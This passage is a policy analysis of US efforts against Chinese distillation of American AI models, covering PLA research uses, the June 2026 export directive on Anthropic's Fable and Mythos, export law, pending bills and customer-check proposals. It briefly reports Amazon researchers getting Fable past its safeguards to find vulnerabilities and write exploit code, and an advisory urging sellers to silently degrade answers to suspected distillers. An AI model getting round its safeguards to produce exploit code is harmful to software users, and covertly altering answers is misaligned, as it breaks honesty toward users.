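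Researchers from PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyber warfare, wanted help with sensitive source code. They considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so they trained a Chinese model to run entirely inside military networks, using GPT-3.5's summaries of software code as training data. They published the paper in 2025, when GPT-3.5 was more than two years old. In another case, researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku, a small, cheap model, to write training examples for software that monitors social media.

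A Chinese open-weight model from 2026 could do either job, and it would suit the first better because the unit could run it on its own network from the start. Refusing the Chinese army access to Claude or GPT today would therefore do little to stop projects like these, even if the refusal worked perfectly.

Losing access could matter more for demanding work. Sunny Cheung, the Jamestown fellow who analysed more than 60 of the papers, says the researchers want the American models' reasoning for surveillance, cyber warfare and tactical decisions. In *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026), he calls step-by-step reasoning the most expensive ability to build and the one in which American laboratories have the clearest lead.

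A delay of a few months probably matters most in cyber warfare, because the two sides compete directly. Suppose a new American model can find serious flaws in widely used software, and a Chinese model can do the same six months later. If American companies fix the flaws in those six months, the Chinese army gets a much less useful weapon, but otherwise the delay achieves little. An army that wants AI to read surveillance footage or sort social media posts is not in such a race and can wait for the next Chinese model.

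Any slowdown among commercial developers would also affect the army, which buys systems built on their models. But the army can keep using the models it already has. Published papers leave out secret work, which may be the work that needs the strongest models.

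## What has the US government done, and what could a law add?

No general US law stops an American company from selling model access to a Chinese-owned firm in Singapore. In June 2026 the government restricted two of Anthropic's models, but the restriction lasted 18 days and cut off Americans as well as foreigners. The government's steps against distillation have mostly been promises, advice and threats. Congress could require sellers to check their buyers and give officials clear authority to restrict access. It would also have to settle whether letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it.

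### The June directive

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for cyber defence.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restriction was necessary.

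Under US export rules, a foreign person is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence in Chicago could therefore have kept using Fable legally. On the letter's wording, an American in London would have needed a licence because of where she was. The directive didn't consider ownership, so a Delaware company that Alibaba owned outright wouldn't have counted as a foreign person, though many of its staff might have.

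It also had nothing to do with a Chinese customer. Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, write code that showed how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor flaws.

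Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, restricting Fable did little to keep that ability from foreigners, but Anthropic ran the test itself. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that BIS hadn't needed formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

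### Why everyone lost access

The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic says it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It therefore switched off both models for all users.

Checking passports wouldn't have been enough. A Chinese passport shows its holder's citizenship, but not whether she is a permanent resident of the United States. Anthropic would have needed a second document to show that, and would have had to check her location each time she used the model.

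Much of the difficulty came from the lack of notice. Suppose Anthropic had to check 100 million users, software handled 95% of them, and staff spent five minutes on each of the others. The staff would need about 417,000 hours, or a year's work for 230 people. A large company could afford this, but it couldn't finish the checks in an evening.

Business customers would have been harder still. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable and has employees in Canada, sued the government on June 23. To serve only Legion's American staff, Anthropic would have had to trust the company to keep its Canadian staff out. Rozenshtein points out that the directive even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, who might have included some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

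The government relaxed the directive in two stages. On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to organisations named in an annex to a second letter. This permission also covered the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

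Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own measurement, blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It had also agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity, according to Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*. These terms applied regardless of who was using the model, and the new classifier also blocked more harmless coding requests from honest users.

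A nationality rule is easier to enforce when the government names a few organisations and makes each responsible for its own staff. On a service with millions of users, the government would need to give the seller months to prepare, and some barred users would still get access. Brokers who pay Indonesians to verify Claude accounts for Chinese customers could pay Americans instead.

### Is using a model an export?

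Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The second lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries, including China and Russia. BIS does this in an "is informed" letter, which takes effect without public consultation.

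The second power fits a ban on Chinese and Russian intelligence agencies much better than a ban that covered a Canadian lawyer. Mayer Brown calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

A more basic problem with using export law against Chinese-owned buyers is that a customer who uses Claude never receives its weights. In three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet isn't an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. Companies have relied on those opinions since.

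One reply the government could make is that distillation lets a user extract a model's abilities, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but under export rules, giving that version to a foreigner in the United States still isn't an export. The distillation argument is also a poor reason to restrict a customer who asks for a few hundred translations.

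The other reply is that some of a model's answers are controlled technology. Export rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein thinks this arguably includes answers that would help someone build tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers, but justifying a ban on all foreign use would also require evidence that the seller's filters don't work.

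A court may no longer need to decide any of this, because the directive was withdrawn. Kessler has since said that companies know BIS has "tools at our disposal", so the government evidently thinks it could issue a similar directive again.

### Promises, advice and threats

The government's measures against distillation require much less of anyone. On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent a memorandum to the heads of federal agencies. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), he promised that the administration would:

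- tell American AI companies about distillers' identities and methods
- help the companies coordinate their defences
- develop best practices with them
- explore ways to hold foreign distillers accountable.

These are tasks for the government. Sellers didn't have to check customers or close accounts, and Chinese laboratories faced no penalty. The next day, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

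In June, President Trump signed a separate memorandum that directs the military and intelligence agencies to protect frontier models from foreign theft, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. The memorandum also forbids vendors from disabling AI systems that American forces depend on unless the government approves. A seller can therefore promise to cut off any customer that breaks its terms except the US military.

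In a joint advisory on September 8, US security agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu had been distilling versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. Awareness is a much weaker claim than compulsion, so the advisory adds little to the argument that Beijing forces companies to misuse American models.

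According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the agencies recommended that American AI companies look for unusual accounts, including subscriptions with far more use than one person would need, and share intelligence with each other and with cloud providers and resellers. They also recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful for training.

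The last recommendation would bring back the kind of silent safeguard that Anthropic dropped from Fable in June after developers objected.

The advisory didn't ban anyone from selling to the six companies. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that when Chinese companies' covert distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. Sanctions would affect far more than model access, because they could block a company's payments and property. Until the government imposes them, an American seller can follow its own policy.

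### Bills in Congress

The main bill on distillation is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on April 22, 2026, a week after its introduction. It still needed to pass the full House and the Senate, either alone or as part of the annual defence bill, and get the president's signature.

The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify foreign companies that distill American models without permission, and the networks that supply them with fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of the distillers and report to Congress every year for three years. Officials would have to assess how much distillation contributes to each laboratory's models, which could fill a large gap in the evidence.

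A committee of officials would then vote on whether to add each distiller, and certain companies it majority-owns, to the Entity List. The president could also impose sanctions but wouldn't have to. An article in Just Security considers this discretion useful because the government could offer to withhold sanctions if a laboratory closed its fraudulent accounts and made commitments that outsiders could verify. But the article acknowledges that the United States has often responded weakly to Chinese theft of intellectual property. A laboratory that expects another weak response has little reason to negotiate.

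The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS authority over remote access to technology whose export it already controls. The House passed it in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June.

The two bills depend on each other more than they appear to. Putting Moonshot on the Entity List would restrict exports to it, but under BIS's old opinions, selling it an API account isn't an export. The Remote Access Security Act would change that only if the model were also a controlled item. BIS dropped the Biden administration's rule that put some models' weights on the control list, so officials would need to write a new rule.

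### Six ways to combine checks with monitoring

Most of the proposals for combining the two policies extend something that sellers or BIS already do. The table shows the main loophole each would close and the main one it would leave open.

| Proposal | Closes | Leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Know-your-customer duties for sellers, clouds and resellers | accounts under invented names | real people who rent out verified accounts |
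| Disclosure of ultimate owners | a parent company hidden behind several others | a local person who holds the shares for someone else |
| Ownership rule like the Affiliates Rule | a new subsidiary of a listed company | a 49% stake, or a laboratory that isn't listed |
| Access tiers by capability | strangers who use the strongest models | distillation of the next strongest |
| Sharing indicators between sellers | a distiller who changes seller after a ban | methods that no seller has noticed |
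| Allied rules | proxies and shell companies in allied countries | countries that don't join |

At present, a reseller that ignores Anthropic's ownership rule breaks a contract. A know-your-customer law could fine resellers that don't check their own customers. That would make it harder to use an American shell company to supply a proxy, though it wouldn't directly affect a proxy operator in Shenzhen.

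Congress would probably want to exempt small customers, but distillers could exploit an exemption based on spending. In the June campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, the average account made 26 exchanges a day, or 780 a month. If each exchange used 1,000 input and 1,000 output tokens, the account would cost about $19 a month at Claude Opus 5.5's prices, so a law that exempted accounts spending under $100 a month would not cover it. The duty to check customers would therefore have to apply to groups of accounts that share a payment card or connection, and the seller would need monitoring to find those groups.

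The Atlantic Council wants buyers to disclose their owners, which sellers can already ask for in their contracts. A law could add a penalty for lying, which might deter the director of an ordinary company but probably not someone who already uses stolen cards.

BIS's Affiliates Rule would extend licence requirements to companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but it is suspended through January 10, 2027. The distillation bill refers to majority-owned affiliates, so it could leave out a fifty-fifty venture that the BIS rule would cover.

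How well an ownership rule of this kind works depends on who is on the Entity List. As of mid-July 2026, BIS hadn't added anyone to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to figures S&P Global attributes to the Center for Strategic and International Studies. A laboratory that isn't on the list, directly or through an owner, could set up any number of subsidiaries without triggering the rule. The rule also wouldn't cover model access unless the government treated access as an export.

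Under a system of access tiers, almost anyone could use a weak model, but only customers who had passed detailed checks could use the strongest ones. The government's June 26 permission for Mythos was an improvised version of this system. At about the same time, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

Tiers would reduce the number of customers a seller has to examine closely, but choosing the boundary is difficult. Zhipu turned to Opus 4.6 when Fable's safeguards hindered it, so restricting only the newest model would still leave a lot to copy. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for the models it worries about, which would at least let developers know in advance whether their models were covered. Officials would have to keep revising the thresholds, since a restriction achieves little once an open-weight model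 can do the same work.

**Sharing indicators.** OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already exchange some warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, but uncertainty about antitrust law limits what they tell each other, because competitors that discuss customers may appear to be dividing up a market. An article in Just Security says courts would probably allow narrow sharing about fraudulent accounts, but cautious company lawyers would still slow it down. It recommends that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issue guidance like their 2014 statement on cybersecurity, and that Congress then provide legal protection.

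A shared warning system could also spread mistakes. A company that Anthropic wrongly flags today can switch to GPT. If sellers automatically banned each other's suspects, that company could lose all three American suppliers at once. Sellers could avoid this by treating a warning as a reason to investigate and letting the customer appeal.

**Allied rules.** Most of the accounts that Moonshot used to forward its customers' requests appeared to be in Singapore or Japan, where American law has limited reach over proxies. The distillation bill would require a strategy for working with allies on detection and prevention. The spyware trade suggests that sellers of restricted access will look for countries that don't join. Allied governments may hesitate to join because some host the Chinese-owned businesses that the rules would affect, and because their citizens lost access to Fable in June.

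The proposals could work together on a single purchase. Suppose a Singapore retailer applies for a Claude account and discloses that it is 60% owned by a Chinese company. The owner isn't on any government list, so the seller accepts the retailer but gives it access only to a middle tier of models and stores its requests for 30 days. Two months later, another seller reports that accounts sharing the retailer's payment card have been collecting reasoning traces. The first seller can then compare the retailer's requests with its stated business before deciding whether to close the account.

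Anthropic would refuse the same retailer on the first day under its ownership rule. The combined design takes more staff time and still depends on the retailer sending any distillation traffic through accounts that the two sellers can connect.

### Objections

Industry objected mainly to the process behind the June directive. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't oppose extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

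Altman's objection applies most strongly to access tiers, which can let officials favour some companies over their competitors. It applies less to a published ownership rule, since a buyer could tell in advance whether it qualified. Sellers also have an interest in how access is decided, because each now picks its own customers.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress raised similar concerns in a letter to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same abilities as Fable, whether Commerce had tested those models to the same standard, and whether Lutnick had followed the public notice process that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies.

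Industry groups worry that the distillation bill would burden cloud providers. If the government listed or sanctioned a laboratory, cloud companies and resellers would have to check whether any of their customers were affiliated with it. Sanctions could also affect American firms that have built products on the laboratory's open-weight models. The Just Security author, who supports the bill, thinks the government should give companies time to withdraw and should license some harmless uses.

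EFF, a digital civil liberties group, objects on free speech grounds. In the 1990s it fought export controls on encryption software and helped establish that American law protects code as speech. It argues that restrictions on AI models raise the same concerns, especially when officials impose them without clear standards. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules. Its argument is therefore stronger against a blanket ban on foreigners than against a rule requiring companies to disclose their owners.

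The free speech argument might also limit sanctions. The law that presidents use to impose them exempts "informational materials", and Harvard Law Review says that a model and its answers arguably qualify. If a court agreed, the government could still freeze a Chinese laboratory's bank account but might have trouble using that law to ban the sale of a model's answers to the laboratory.

### China's own limits

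Any American rule would operate alongside Chinese ones. The Chinese government already discourages the use of Western models and could restrict it further. If it did, some of the customers that monitored sales are meant to attract would stop buying, regardless of US policy. Those who kept buying covertly would be hiding from the Chinese government as well as the American one, which might make them even less willing to identify themselves to a seller.

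After the September advisory, China's commerce ministry threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies, Broadband Breakfast reports. The ministry didn't specify the countermeasures.

Chinese law could also obstruct American checks on buyers. Article 36 of the Data Security Law forbids organisations in China to give data stored there to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary could disclose its shareholders from its own files, but the parent might need Beijing's permission to show American investigators whether it had trained a model on Claude's answers.
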